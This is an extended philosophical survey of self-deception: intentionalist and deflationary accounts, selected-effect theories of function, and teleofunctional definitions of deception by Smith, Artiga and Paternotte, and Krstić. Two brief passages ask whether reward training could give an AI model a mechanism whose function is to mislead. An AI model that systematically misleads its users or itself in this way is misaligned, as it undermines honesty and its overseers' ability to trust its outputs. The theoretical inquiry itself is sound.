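# Self-deception as biased cognition selected for its effects: teleofunctional accounts and their application to trained AI models

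## Self-deception and the puzzle of deceiving without intending to

Self-deception is forming or keeping a false or unwarranted belief through one's own motivated handling of the evidence. Typical examples are a husband who will not see that his wife is having an affair and parents who feel sure that their son takes no drugs. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists all write about self-deception but agree on little, including how to define it. According to teleofunctional accounts, it has a purpose even though nobody need intend it, because selection favoured the mechanism that distorts belief. These accounts are meant to solve a puzzle that arises in ordinary cases.

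Alfred Mele's *Real self-deception* (1997) describes a case that philosophers still argue over. Sid is very fond of Roz, a college classmate with whom he often studies. Roz refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a steady boyfriend. Sid wants Roz to love him, so he decides that she is playing hard to get to encourage him to keep trying and to prove that his love comes near to hers. He then takes each refusal as evidence that she loves him, when it should have led him to drop that belief.

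People often misread one another, usually through plain error. In *Deception and Division* (1986), the philosopher Donald Davidson describes a mistake of his own. He and a companion hired a guide for a morning in a Kenyan game park, and afterwards he remarked how odd it was that the man had a high voice, wore a skirt and was called Helen. Davidson called his assumption stupid, but he did not count it as a simple case of self-deception, since he had never considered and rejected the idea that the guide was a woman. He also had no stake in the answer, whereas Sid wants Roz to love him. Sid has strong evidence that she does not, and he would easily see what it meant if he did not want her to.

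### Deceiving oneself on the model of deceiving another

The word "self-deception" suggests that what Sid is doing resembles ordinary deception, in which the deceiver believes that some proposition p is false and sets out to make the victim believe p. The traditional account of self-deception puts one person in both roles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains, an intention to deceive would distinguish self-deception from mere error and would also make sense of why people hold self-deceivers responsible.

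It also leads to two paradoxes. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, illustrates them with a businesswoman whose firm shows every sign of failure. She is intelligent enough to read the signs, yet she insists that things are picking up and takes out a loan against profits she expects any day.

The static paradox concerns her state of mind. As the deceiver she must believe that the business will fail, and as the victim she must believe that it will not. She would have to hold both beliefs at the same time, which looks impossible.

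The dynamic paradox concerns how a person could come to deceive herself. A deceiver follows a plan that works only while the victim does not know about it, but in self-deception the deceiver and the victim are the same person. If she knows what she is doing, she should not fall for it, and if she does not know, it is hard to see how she can be carrying out a plan. A minority of philosophers have concluded that self-deception, strictly speaking, never happens.

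Davidson made the static paradox less troubling. He held that nobody can believe a plain contradiction such as "I am bald and I am not bald", but that a person can believe each half separately, provided they never put the two together. We then need to explain how the person keeps them apart.

Psychologists have tried to find people in this double state. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played recorded voices to their subjects. Some who wrongly denied that a voice was their own still showed bodily reactions that go with recognising it, such as a change in the skin's electrical response. Gur and Sackeim inferred that these subjects also believed, without being aware of it, that the voice was theirs. Mele replied that the body may react to a familiar voice at a lower threshold than is needed to form a belief, and he pointed to another team's finding of similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances.

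George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had subjects hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear, and then do it again after hearing that a change in tolerance was the sign of a healthy heart. There is good evidence that many tried to shift their tolerance in the favourable direction, and most denied having tried. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers unconsciously believed they had tried. Mele replies that people can act on a motive without believing at any level that they are doing so, which seems right. The experiments show motivated behaviour that people sincerely fail to notice, but they don't show that people believe both p and not-p. They don't rule this out either, and Mele does not claim that they do.

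### Keeping the intention

On intentionalist accounts, self-deceivers intend to bring about their own false belief. Philosophers who defend these accounts have to separate the deceiver from the deceived, and they do so either by dividing the mind into parts or by spreading the deception over time.

Davidson explained self-deception by dividing the mind. In his example, Carlos has failed his driving test twice and his instructor is discouraging, though Carlos knows the examiner and has some faith in his own charm. He is aware that his total evidence points to failure. The thought hurts, so he tries to make himself believe that he will pass, perhaps by dwelling on the hopeful signs and pushing the others into the background. Up to this point his reasoning is practical and quite sane. He becomes irrational when he suspends a rule he normally follows, the requirement of total evidence, by which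 a thinker should believe whatever all the available evidence best supports. Davidson supposed that a boundary in the mind cuts this rule off. In the extreme case, Carlos's original belief that he will fail is also behind the boundary, where it continues to cause the hopeful belief that contradicts it.

David Pears went further and treated the deceiving part of the mind as a separate centre of agency. He also suggested that self-deceivers must forget, or hide from themselves, how they came by their belief. Davidson objected that a person who has really forgotten has a consistent state of mind, so there is no irrationality left to explain. Carlos could not keep his belief if he forgot, because he has to keep defending it against contrary facts.

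Theories that divide the mind face their own objections. Van Leeuwen argues that a deceiving part would need the goal of deceiving, the opposite belief, a way of passing information to the rest of the mind, and knowledge of what the rest already knows. Such a part would be close to a second person, and the philosopher Mark Johnston compared the result to multiple personality. Both direct this objection at Davidson, but it fits Pears better, because Davidson described the boundaries between parts of the mind as conceptual aids to coherent description and doubted that they mark permanent divisions. However, he declined to say in any detail how people keep the opposed beliefs apart. Krstić (2025) raises a different objection in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, arguing that if one part of a person deceives another part, the person has not deceived himself.

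Spreading the deceit over time avoids this paradox, because the person deceives himself at one time and is deceived at a later one. In Davidson's example, a man who dreads a meeting a year away writes the wrong date in his appointment book and counts on his bad memory to make him believe it. Mele describes a prankster, Ike, who writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class that day, forgets that he made it up, and believes the entry when he reads it weeks later. Neither man much resembles Sid, who needs no time to forget. Davidson himself said that his example was not a pure case of self-deception.

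José Luis Bermúdez defended the intentionalist view with fewer assumptions in *Defending intentionalist accounts of self-deception* (1997), a commentary published with Mele's article. He argued that self-deceivers need not intend to believe something false. They may intend only to believe p, whether or not it is true, and that plan is not obviously self-defeating. They can also act intentionally without being conscious of the intention. If they do hold contradictory beliefs, those beliefs may stay separate for ordinary reasons, such as limits on how people search their memories.

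Bermúdez seems to have shown that intentional self-deception is possible without paradox, but Mele's challenge to the idea that it is what usually happens still stands. Mele allows that such hidden intentions could exist, but asks what in the behaviour of people like Sid cannot be explained without them. Bermúdez replies that desire alone does not explain why people bias their thinking in some cases but not in others where they want something just as much.

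### Dropping the intention

On deflationary accounts, self-deception occurs when a desire or emotion biases how a person handles evidence, and it requires no intention to deceive. Mele, whose account is the most fully worked out, begins by noting that "deceive" can mean simply to cause someone to believe something false, which people can do unintentionally. He once told his son, sincerely but wrongly, that the son's keys were on the desk, and in this sense he deceived him.

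He then explains how a wish can do the work of a plan. People have biases that operate without any motive. They notice and remember vivid information better than dull information, and when they test a hypothesis they look for what would confirm it more than for what would refute it. A desire can set these habits going. Because Sid hopes that Roz loves him, that is the hypothesis he tests, and the signs in its favour stand out for him. The ordinary habit of looking for confirmation takes over from there, and at no stage does Sid need to know that the evidence is against him. (Mele later added an explanation of such biases by the relative cost of different errors.)

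Some of what a self-deceiver does may even be deliberate. Mele imagines Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died. To comfort herself, she deliberately lingers on photographs that show her with him and turns away from memories of him leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. She comes to believe, falsely, that he loved her most, though she never intended to acquire that belief.

The best evidence that Mele cites is an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim significantly less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy and light consumers differed much less, and the heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. When Kunda made the danger sound modest,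 the difference among the women disappeared. Because the women had all read the same text, the threat is the most likely source of the difference. The women who consumed a lot may have read more critically, or just less carefully, and neither requires an intention to protect a belief.

Mele gives four conditions which, he says, are together enough for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

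1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats evidence that bears on it, or seems to, in a way that some motive has biased.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal way and not by some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence that the person has at the time supports the opposite belief better.

Sid meets all four conditions. Mele does not regard the last as necessary, because people who gather evidence selectively may end up with evidence that favours their false belief, and he would still call them self-deceived.

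Critics complained that the list lets in too much. Some objected that it leaves out the inner tension they considered typical of self-deception, as when the business woman avoids her accountant. Dion Scott-Kakures gave the example of a hungry cat that mishears a noise as food going into its bowl. A motive has biased the cat's perception, but few people would call the cat self-deceived. In *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, Mele (2012) responded with two further conditions. The person consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the belief is false, and reaches the belief by reflective reasoning that they wrongly take to be properly directed. Mele was willing to add these conditions to a list of sufficient conditions, but still denied that self-deception requires tension.

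### Deceit or error

The deflationary account removes both paradoxes and assumes nothing about the mind that psychologists do not already recognise, but what it describes may no longer be deception. Krstić illustrates this with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin about two donkeys in one field. If I shoot your donkey because I take it for mine, I have made a mistake. If I aim at mine and it moves as I fire, so that I hit yours, that is an accident. Deflationists can fairly say that Sid's belief is no accident, since his desire produced it. Krstić agrees but argues that it is still a mistake, because Sid takes a false belief for a true one. Someone who sincerely tells a visitor that Sydney is the capital of Australia makes the same kind of mistake, and misleads the visitor without deceiving him.

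Sid's error differs from the one about Sydney in that a wish explains its direction. But a bias in one direction does not amount to deceit. A shop scale with a worn spring always reads heavy, and it is a fraud only if the shopkeeper bent the spring for that purpose. A deflationist could say that self-deception is not really a kind of deception, though Krstić thinks this claim needs an argument. The deflationist account would then still explain how Sid formed his belief, but no longer why people speak of deceit in his case and not in that of Davidson and the guide.

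A third answer is that self-deception is purposive, meaning that it has an aim or function whether or not any agent intends it. A harmless fly with the stripes of a wasp misleads birds, and it has the stripes because they mislead, though the fly intends nothing. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith applied this idea to people in a 2014 article. He drew on biologists' work on deception by non-human organisms and also, according to the University of New England's *David Livingstone Smith publishes article in 'Philosophia'*, on inhibitory processes in the body, such as the feedback that regulates thyroid hormone production. Smith's definition of self-deception replaces the intention to mislead in the traditional account with a function to mislead.

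The same question now arises about AI models. Developers train them with rewards, changing a model's parameters so that outputs that scored well become more likely. If this training leaves a model systematically inaccurate, the inaccuracy may be mere error, or it may have a purpose that nobody intended.

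## How selection gives a trait a purpose

People usually explain a thing by its purpose when somebody planned it. A knife has a sharp edge because its maker wanted it to cut. Explaining natural traits this way seems more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists the standard complaints, including that such explanations seem to credit nature with a mind or let a future result cause a present trait. Defenders of the selected-effect theory of function answer both complaints by explaining a trait through its past effects. You have a heart because your ancestors' hearts pumped blood. This explanation needs no mind and puts the cause before the effect. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), who criticize the theory in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, grant that it is the most widely accepted of the theories that explain functions by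 their origins.

The theory grew out of the philosopher Larry Wright's proposal in the 1970s that to state a thing's function is to say why it is there. This proposal counts too many effects as functions. Christopher Boorse described a man who does not exercise because he is obese, and who stays obese because he does not exercise. His obesity persists because it prevents exercise, yet it would be odd to call that its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who developed the theory in the 1980s, tied functions to selection, which requires competing alternatives. The man's obesity has no competitor in Boorse's example, so preventing exercise does not count as its function.

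Suppose that some animals in a population have hearts and others have none. Animals whose blood circulates survive better and leave more offspring, which inherit hearts. After enough generations every animal has one. Hearts spread because they pump blood, so pumping blood is what hearts are for. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defines the proper function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, holds roughly that an item has the function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and exists partly because they did. In the formulation that Buller calls standard, selection at some point favoured the trait over alternatives because the trait had produced the effect that is its function.

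Critics pointed out that William Harvey, who described the heart's function in the seventeenth century, knew nothing of natural selection and so cannot have been referring to it. Millikan replied that she was offering a theoretical definition of "function", not describing what people have in mind when they use the word. Chemists likewise define water as H2O, which was true of the water people drank before there were chemists. Neander thought that the theory could also serve as an analysis of the concept. On Millikan's approach, at least, self-deception could involve a function to mislead even if people have no such function in mind when they accuse a friend of deceiving himself.

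### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Hearts also make a thumping noise. In the imagined population, every animal that pumps also thumps, so the animals that thump leave more offspring too. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *for* a trait from selection *of* it to explain why pumping is a function and thumping is not. He defines both in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when the organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the reason.

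Sober illustrated the difference between "selection of" and "selection for" with a toy, which Luque (2016) describes in *From Toys to Games*. The toy has four platforms with holes that get smaller on each level down. When someone puts balls of several sizes and colours on the top platform and shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they happen to be the green ones. There has been selection of green balls, but selection for small size, since a large green ball would have got stuck and a small red one would have fallen through.

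Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection can make this distinction. A breeder can intend to select one trait and not another, but natural selection has no intentions, so they argued that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one was selected for. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replied that selection for a trait is a matter of cause and effect and needs no breeder. His opponents had agreed that a drinker can find out whether the whisky or the ice makes him tipsy by leaving out each in turn. Biologists can similarly ask how animals would fare if their hearts thumped without pumping, or pumped with the sound muffled, and where two genes always occur together, they can disable each separately in the laboratory. Sober seems right, since selection for a trait consists in the same kind of causal fact that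 his opponents accept in the whisky case.

The distinction sets a demanding standard for claims that self-deception has a purpose. Suppose that some mechanism makes people overrate themselves and also keeps them calm, and that people who had it left more children. There was then selection of a mechanism that misleads, but misleading is its function only if the mechanism was kept because it misled people. If people with the mechanism left more children because they were calm, and would have left just as many with accurate beliefs, then the false beliefs are a side effect, like the heart's thump. To find out, we would have to compare people who have both effects with people who have only the calm. That comparison is seldom possible for a trait everybody shares, because selection tends to remove the less successful variants.

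### Failed, accidental and outdated effects

A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, which is why we call it diseased. Millikan's main argument for defining function by history rests on such cases. Robert Cummins had proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to the workings of some larger system, so a part must be able to perform its function. This fits the sense in which clouds function as rain makers in the water cycle, but not a can opener too badly made to open any can, which is still for opening cans. If history fixes the function, an item can have a function it has never been able to perform. But then an exact duplicate of you, assembled by cosmic accident, would have a heart with no function, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

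Philosophers who call functions "normative" often mean only that malfunction is possible, as Justin Garson does in *Functions and Populations*. If self-deception involves a mechanism whose function is to mislead its owner, that mechanism succeeds when she is wrong and malfunctions when she sees the truth. A false belief might therefore come from a fault in one mechanism, such as memory, or from the proper working of another.

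By-products are effects that accompany a selected trait without having helped it to spread. For example, one gene may have two effects on the body, only one of them useful, or a harmful or neutral gene may spread because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome. Alfred Russel Wallace, who co-discovered natural selection with Darwin, doubted that it could explain talents for music or scientific invention, which would have done little for hunter-gatherers. Darwin thought that such talents had come along with practical abilities that did help these people. If he was right, even an elaborate and valuable capacity can be a by-product, so the fact that self-deception is intricate, or sometimes pleasant, is weak evidence that it has a function.

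A trait can also keep its function after it stops being useful. If wings spread because they made flight possible, they are for flying, even if a new predator that hunts only in the air later makes flying dangerous. An effect can also be useful without being a function. Sea turtles dig their nests with their forelegs, but digging nests is not what the forelegs are for, because turtles had them long before any came ashore to nest. Self-deception might therefore have a function even if it now only harms people. Similarly, if a man's inflated view of himself wins him a job, that does not show that the function of the inflated view is to win jobs.

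### Near and distant functions

Sober's distinction separates pumping from thumping, but it doesn't choose between effects in the same causal chain. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes of females of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the *Photinus* males that come down to mate. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, count this as a clear case of deception by a creature that surely has no intentions or beliefs. Thumping and pumping are separate effects of the heart, so an experimenter could in principle remove one and keep the other. The flash, however, gets the female a meal by misleading the male, which brings him within reach. She would get no meal this way if her flashes fooled no males or if the males she fooled always escaped. Misleading and feeding both made a difference, so there was selection for both.

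By pumping, the heart circulates the blood, which feeds the cells and keeps the animal alive. In *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, Fagerberg and Garson argue that only the proximal effect in such a chain is a function, meaning the effect that the trait does not bring about by doing something else. For the heart that is pumping, and the later effects are benefits that normally follow. Most philosophers who have considered the question, including Millikan and Neander, hold that any effect in the chain may count as a function, depending on what one wants to explain. On this view, a heart specialist who says the heart is for pumping and a lung specialist who says it is for getting nutrients to the cells are both right.

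Fagerberg and Garson argue against this tolerance, first because the parts of a body do different jobs. If keeping the animal alive were a function of the heart, it would also be a function of the liver and the lungs, and the organs would no longer differ in what they are for. They also argue that when a car stalls, no part of the engine is making the car go, but a mechanic who concluded that every part was faulty would waste time replacing a sound crankshaft. Finally, a clot in an artery can stop the blood from circulating while the heart is healthy, so failure to circulate blood cannot be what makes a heart diseased.

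Neander had already seen the problem with diagnosis. When blocked Fallopian tubes make an animal infertile, biologists do not say that the ovaries are malfunctioning. She kept all the functions but said that a trait malfunctions only when it cannot perform its most specific one. Fagerberg and Garson find this needlessly complicated. Their arguments from repair and disease do show that we should use the near function to find faults, but Neander agreed, and it does not follow that distant effects are never functions.

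Distant functions may also help determine what a device computes. Suppose a circuit with two inputs outputs 10 volts if both inputs are at 10, nothing if both are at zero, and 5 volts otherwise. If only 10 volts counts as "on", the output is on exactly when both inputs are on. If 5 volts also counts as "on", the output is on whenever at least one input is. The voltages alone do not settle which of these computations the circuit performs, but what the rest of the machine does with a 5-volt signal might. Fresco (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, defends an approach to such indeterminacy that appeals, when needed, to wide and distal functions, which reach beyond the device itself.

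Which effect counts as the function determines when the firefly's flash has succeeded. If the function is to get food, the flash fails whenever the male escapes, and misleading him is only the method. If the function is to mislead him, the flash succeeds once he takes the female for a mate, even if he then gets away. Krstić chooses the nearer effect, and so can treat the deception as the function and the meal as a benefit. A philosopher who allows several functions can say the flash is for both, which still makes misleading one of its functions. Only someone who counted the last effect in the chain as the sole function would have to deny that the flash has a function to mislead.

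Counting only the nearest effect as the function carries a risk too, because the answer depends on what one takes the trait to be. If the trait is the firefly's light organ, its nearest effect is to give off light, and it misleads by doing so. Misleading is then a distal effect and, by Fagerberg and Garson's rule, not a function. Misleading is the nearest effect only if the trait is the behaviour of flashing in another species' pattern. Self-deception raises the same problem. A mechanism that draws Sid's attention to hopeful signs misleads him by directing his attention, so a strict reader could say that its only function is to direct attention.

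### Which processes count as selection

Luque shows that selection can work without weeding anything out, unlike the toy, which never lets the larger balls through. He imagines five pairs of birds that land on an island with plenty of food. One pair digests food twice as fast as the others and so has more time to breed. Every bird leaves offspring and none dies young, yet the genes of the fast pair spread through the population. In a computer animation he built to replace the toy, blue balls make two copies of themselves in each generation and red balls make one. No ball disappears, but by the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones.

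Selection may also occur outside evolution. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever presses it more often and stops doing the other things it tried. Pressing the lever had an effect, the arrival of food, that explains why this behaviour persisted and the others did not. Millikan's theory covers learned behaviours, customs, words and tools. Garson, in *Function, selection, and construction in the brain*, argues that a theory confined to evolution would have little to offer neuroscience, because some brain functions are too new to have evolved. For example, some brain structures support reading, which is recent in evolutionary terms.

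To cover such cases, Garson proposes a generalised selected-effect theory, on which a thing's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it reproduce more, or simply last longer, than its rivals in a population. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, do not have offspring, but some persist while their neighbours wither. Whatever a synapse did that helped it persist can therefore become its function.

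Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, objects that this is far too liberal. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist the waves, so a theory that gives neurons functions for outlasting their neighbours may also give functions to rocks. Roloff adds that functions based on mere persistence explain little. Garson replies that individuals form a population only if they affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Synapses compete, so one survives at another's expense, whereas a soft pebble would wear away just as fast without the hard one beside it. This answers the objection for an ordinary beach, but perhaps not for every case, since a boulder can shelter the stones behind it and so affect how long they last.

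Millikan's account doesn't need the extension, because it also allows for derived functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. If a mechanism in the brain evolved to produce useful connections or habits, its products have functions even though they have no ancestors that did the same job. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* defends this approach against Garson, who concedes that it would give synapses their functions but thinks it lacks elegance.

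A mechanism has the function of misleading only if it was selected because it misled. If evolution alone conferred functions, that selection would have to have happened among our remote ancestors, and evidence for it would have to bear on how they lived. If learning also confers functions, one person could acquire such a mechanism in a single lifetime, perhaps because explaining away rejections was repeatedly rewarding, and an AI model could acquire one too if reward training is a kind of selection.

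## Definitions that replace the intention to deceive with a function to mislead

The mirror orchid of the Mediterranean has no nectar. Its flower looks roughly like the female of a local wasp and gives off a scent close to the one she uses to attract males. When a male tries to mate with the flower, pollen sticks to his body, and he leaves some of it on the next mirror orchid he tries to mate with. Orchids that fooled more wasps left more offspring, so the function of the shape and scent is to fool wasps. The orchid has no mind and so no intentions, but it still deceives the wasp.

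David Livingstone Smith took deception of this kind, and not one person's lie to another, as his model for self-deception. He thought that existing theories were flawed and argued for the biological model in "The form and function of self-deception", an article in the journal *Sistemi Intelligenti*, according to the University of New England's *David Smith publishes in Italian cognitive science journal*. His 2014 article in *Philosophia* contains the definition on which the teleofunctional account rests. As Krstić quotes it, it concerns two organisms, and the first deceives the second if and only if:

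1. the second organism has a character C whose purpose is to represent some feature of its world accurately;
2. the first organism has a character C* whose purpose is to make C misrepresent that feature;
3. C* makes C misrepresent the feature by doing what C* is for.

In biology, a character is any trait of an organism, and a purpose here is a selected-effect function. In the orchid's case, C is the wasp's capacity to recognise females, and C* is the flower's shape and scent.

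Each part of the definition excludes something. A dandelion uses the wind to spread its seeds but does not deceive it, because the wind represents nothing. Male jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and dimpled glass resemble a female's back. The bottles mislead the beetles, but brewers didn't dimple the glass for that purpose, so this is not deception. The last condition concerns how the error comes about. If the orchid's scent happened to be slightly poisonous, and a wasp drugged by it mistook a pebble for a female, the scent would have caused his error, but not by imitating a female, which is its function.

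### Deceiver and victim in one organism

This definition covers self-deception when the two organisms are the same one. An organism deceives itself when it has one component whose function is to represent some feature of the world accurately and another whose function is to make the first misrepresent it, and the second causes the misrepresentation by performing its function. In Sid's case, C would be whatever capacities he uses to judge how other people feel about him, and C* would be whatever makes Roz's refusals look like encouragement.

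Neither paradox arises. C* need not believe anything, so Sid need not believe that Roz does not love him. C* also follows no plan, so Sid has no plan to hide from himself. Van Leeuwen's objection that a deceiving part would be nearly a second person does not apply either, because C*, like the orchid, can mislead without a mind.

Smith can also answer Krstić's objection that a person is not self-deceived when one part of him deceives another. On Smith's definition, the organism deceives by means of its traits, as an orchid deceives a wasp with its scent. A person can therefore deceive himself through one of his parts, just as a man who hits himself with his own hand has still hit himself.

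Smith's comparison with the regulation of thyroid hormones illustrates how one part of a body can have the job of making another part fail. The pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, releases a hormone that stimulates the thyroid to make its own hormones. As these build up in the blood, they cause the pituitary to release less, and the thyroid slows down. Selection shaped both the thyroid's production of hormones and the process that limits it. This arrangement involves no intention by one part of the body to thwart another, and physiologists see no paradox in it.

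The comparison shows that one body can contain components that work against each other, which is enough to answer the charge that self-deception is incoherent. It is a weaker model of deception, because the feedback keeps the hormones at a useful level and so helps the thyroid do its job better, whereas C* makes C do its job badly. Pain suppression is a closer model. An injured animal that is fleeing may feel little pain because pathways from its brain block signals from the wound, so one process prevents another from registering real damage.

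The wasp's case also differs from Sid's because the orchid presents false evidence to a capacity that is working normally, whereas a mechanism inside Sid's own brain might alter the capacity itself. Artiga and Paternotte mention parasites that act on a host's nervous system, including one that makes small crustaceans swim at the surface of the water, where predators are more likely to eat them than at the bottom. They concede that a full theory of deception may have to account for such cases, since some philosophers hold that deceiving someone requires causing the false belief in a normal way. On that view, inserting something into a person's brain could give him a false belief without deceiving him. Sid at least arrives at his belief by interpreting what Roz says, which is closer to the wasp's case than to the crustacean's.

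None of this establishes that Sid has a component like C*. A deflationist can agree that something in him leads him to interpret refusals as encouragement but deny that this is its function. Smith's definition states what the mechanism's history would have to be, but evidence about that history has to come from elsewhere.

### Defining deception by who gains

Biologists who study animal signals face a similar problem, because they cannot appeal to a firefly's intentions to tell a deceptive signal from a mistaken one. Most of them appeal to gains and losses. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential version, which Artiga and Paternotte set out before criticising it. It begins with a measure of information. If q is a state of the world and m is a signal, the information that m carries about q is

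I(m,q) = log2(P(q|m)/P(q))

where P(q) is the probability of q before the signal and P(q|m) is its probability given the signal. If the signal makes no difference to the probability, the result is 0. Each doubling of the probability adds 1, and each halving subtracts 1.

In the firefly example again, now with invented numbers, a meadow holds 20 *Photinus* females and 80 females of the predatory *Photuris*. On a given evening, 16 of the *Photinus* females and 4 of the *Photuris* females give the *Photinus* flash. The probability that a given female is *Photinus* is 0.2 before any flash and 16/20, or 0.8, once she has flashed. The flash therefore carries log2(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits of information about the state "this is a *Photinus*" and log2(0.2/0.8) = −2 bits about the state "this is a *Photuris*".

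For Skyrms, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the state that obtains or raises the probability of one that does not. When a *Photuris* female imitates the flash of a *Photinus* female, the signal does both. When a *Photinus* female sends the same flash, it changes the probabilities in the same way but carries no misinformation, because she is what the flash suggests.

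Misinformation in this sense is common and often involves no deception. Suppose all the monkeys in a troop give the same call for eagles and leopards, each predator appears on one morning in a hundred, and the two never appear together. When a leopard appears, the call raises the probability of an eagle from 0.01 to 0.5, which is more than five doublings. There is no eagle, so the call carries misinformation, but no monkey is deceiving another. The philosopher Gregory McWhirter used half-truths of this sort to argue that misinformation is not enough for deception, because the whole troop uses the call in the same way and listeners have learned how to interpret it.

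Skyrms adds two conditions. Senders must systematically gain from the signal and receivers must systematically lose, compared with what would happen if the receiver knew the true state and responded to it as well as possible. A *Photinus* male who knew that a *Photuris* was flashing would keep away, so he would live and she would go hungry. Her flash leaves her better off than that and him worse off, so it is deceptive. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard and calls in alarm gains nothing by it, so its call is an error rather than deception.

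### Removing benefit and harm from the definition

Artiga and Paternotte agree that a definition has to separate deception from error. They also want the definition to cover the cases that scientists and ordinary speakers agree are deception, including human lies, and they argue that definitions like Skyrms's leave out many of these.

One problem is that deceivers do not always send signals. The sea dragon is a fish that looks like seaweed. Some passion flowers have growths that look like butterfly eggs close to hatching, and *Heliconius* butterflies, whose larvae eat the plants, avoid such eggs. On a widely used definition, a signal works because the receiver evolved to respond to it, and no animal evolved to respond to fake eggs or to fish that look like seaweed.

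Deception also does not always harm its victim. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp led Nikkie to leave him alone, then Yeroen deceived him, whether or not leaving Yeroen alone harmed Nikkie.

The boldest claim is that deception need not benefit the deceiver. People tell white lies for the sake of others, sometimes at their own expense. In games where one player sends information to another, the economists Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy found that about a third of participants were willing to give up a dollar to tell a lie that earned the other player ten (Krstić 2025, *Deception and Self-Deception*).

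Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal that deceives at its own expense or for its victim's good, so they imagined some. In one example, a monkey that can spot a stealthy predator warns its group with the call for a different predator. The others flee in a way that suits the wrong predator but is still better than staying put. The call also draws the predator's attention to the monkey that gave it, but the behaviour could spread if the monkeys it saves are relatives. Imaginary cases are fair evidence about a definition, which has to fit possible cases as well as actual ones. But this one is not very persuasive, because it is natural to say that the call has come to mean either predator. The human lies are more persuasive examples. Artiga and Paternotte also accept that deceivers usually gain and victims usually lose, so biologists can still use gains and losses to find deception in the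 field.

Artiga and Paternotte call something deceptive if its function is to cause a misinformative state, or to prevent someone from acquiring a piece of information, and it does lead to such a state. Because their definition depends on purpose, whereas Skyrms had located misinformation in the signal, a deceiver need not send a signal at all. Function also separates deception from error. When an honest monkey mistakenly gives an alarm call at a bush, it misinforms the troop, but monkeys give such calls because the calls have been right often enough.

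This definition is close to Smith's, but Artiga and Paternotte see two differences. Smith relies on teleosemantics, the theory that what a mental state represents depends on biological functions, whereas they leave open what misinformation is and would accept Skyrms's measure of it. They also allow intentions to give things functions. When Bill Clinton denied having sexual relations with "that woman", his words had the function of producing a false belief because he intended them to produce one.

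Smith follows Millikan's theory of functions. Because an individual intention is not copied from any earlier item, he concludes that his approach supports a view of self-deception without intentions. He may not need so strong a conclusion, since a plan might get a derived function, in Millikan's sense, from the capacity for planning.

Artiga and Paternotte consider the objection that perhaps no deceptive trait lasts long enough to acquire a function, because victims evolve to detect deceivers and deceivers evolve to escape detection. This objection also bears on self-deception. They reply that a trait can have a function without being stable or universal. For example, some male scorpion flies imitate females to receive the insects that males bring as courtship gifts. These imitators remain a minority, but nobody doubts that their behaviour is an adaptation.

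A wasp that is not fooled by orchids leaves more offspring than its rivals, at the orchid's expense. In self-deception, however, C and C* belong to the same organism, and both are passed on only if it reproduces. If C* spread because it made C go wrong, the error must at some time have helped the organism or its relatives. The definition of self-deception need not mention benefit, but the history that gives the mechanism its function will usually involve benefit.

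### Function and result in Krstić's account

Krstić builds on Artiga and Paternotte's definition but takes human deception as his model. In his main example, some women in Renaissance Venice dilated their pupils with an extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant, because Venetians admired the look. Modern studies suggest that this worked because people's pupils widen most when they look at someone who arouses them. Wide pupils therefore gave the false impression that a woman was aroused, which made her more attractive. The women knew that the extract made them prettier but not how, so Krstić concludes that they deceived people without intending to.

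Krstić distinguishes the result of a behaviour from its function in such cases. The women wanted the result, which was to look more attractive, but did not know that the function was to mislead people. He counts the later gain as only a result because he takes functions to be proximal.

The example works only if wide pupils attract because they suggest arousal, and not simply because people like large dark eyes. The studies that Krstić cites support this, but they do not establish what Venetians responded to. The practice must also have caught on because it misled, which Krstić infers from its success. The choice of description matters too, as it did with the firefly's light organ. The extract's nearest effect is a wide pupil, and misleading becomes the nearest effect only if we ask what wide pupils are for.

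Krstić thinks self-deception usually works in the same way. He imagines a friend who fails at his job and blames his boss for managing badly. The friend may notice that blaming the boss makes him feel better, but not that it does so by misleading him. Blaming the boss has the function of misleading him, and his relief is a result of this. On another occasion the boss may really be at fault, and then the same behaviour has no such function. Krstić therefore always assigns functions to a behaviour in a context.

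In the book, Krstić gives four conditions, which he regards as necessary and together sufficient. A person S deceives himself about whether p, by doing something in a certain context, if and only if:

1. S does it because of a desire, emotion or interest, or as part of a strategy that may be unconscious;
2. the function of doing it in that context is to mislead;
3. S is "not being himself", since he does not normally do this in that context;
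4. S becomes misled about whether p, at least partly because the behaviour has that function.

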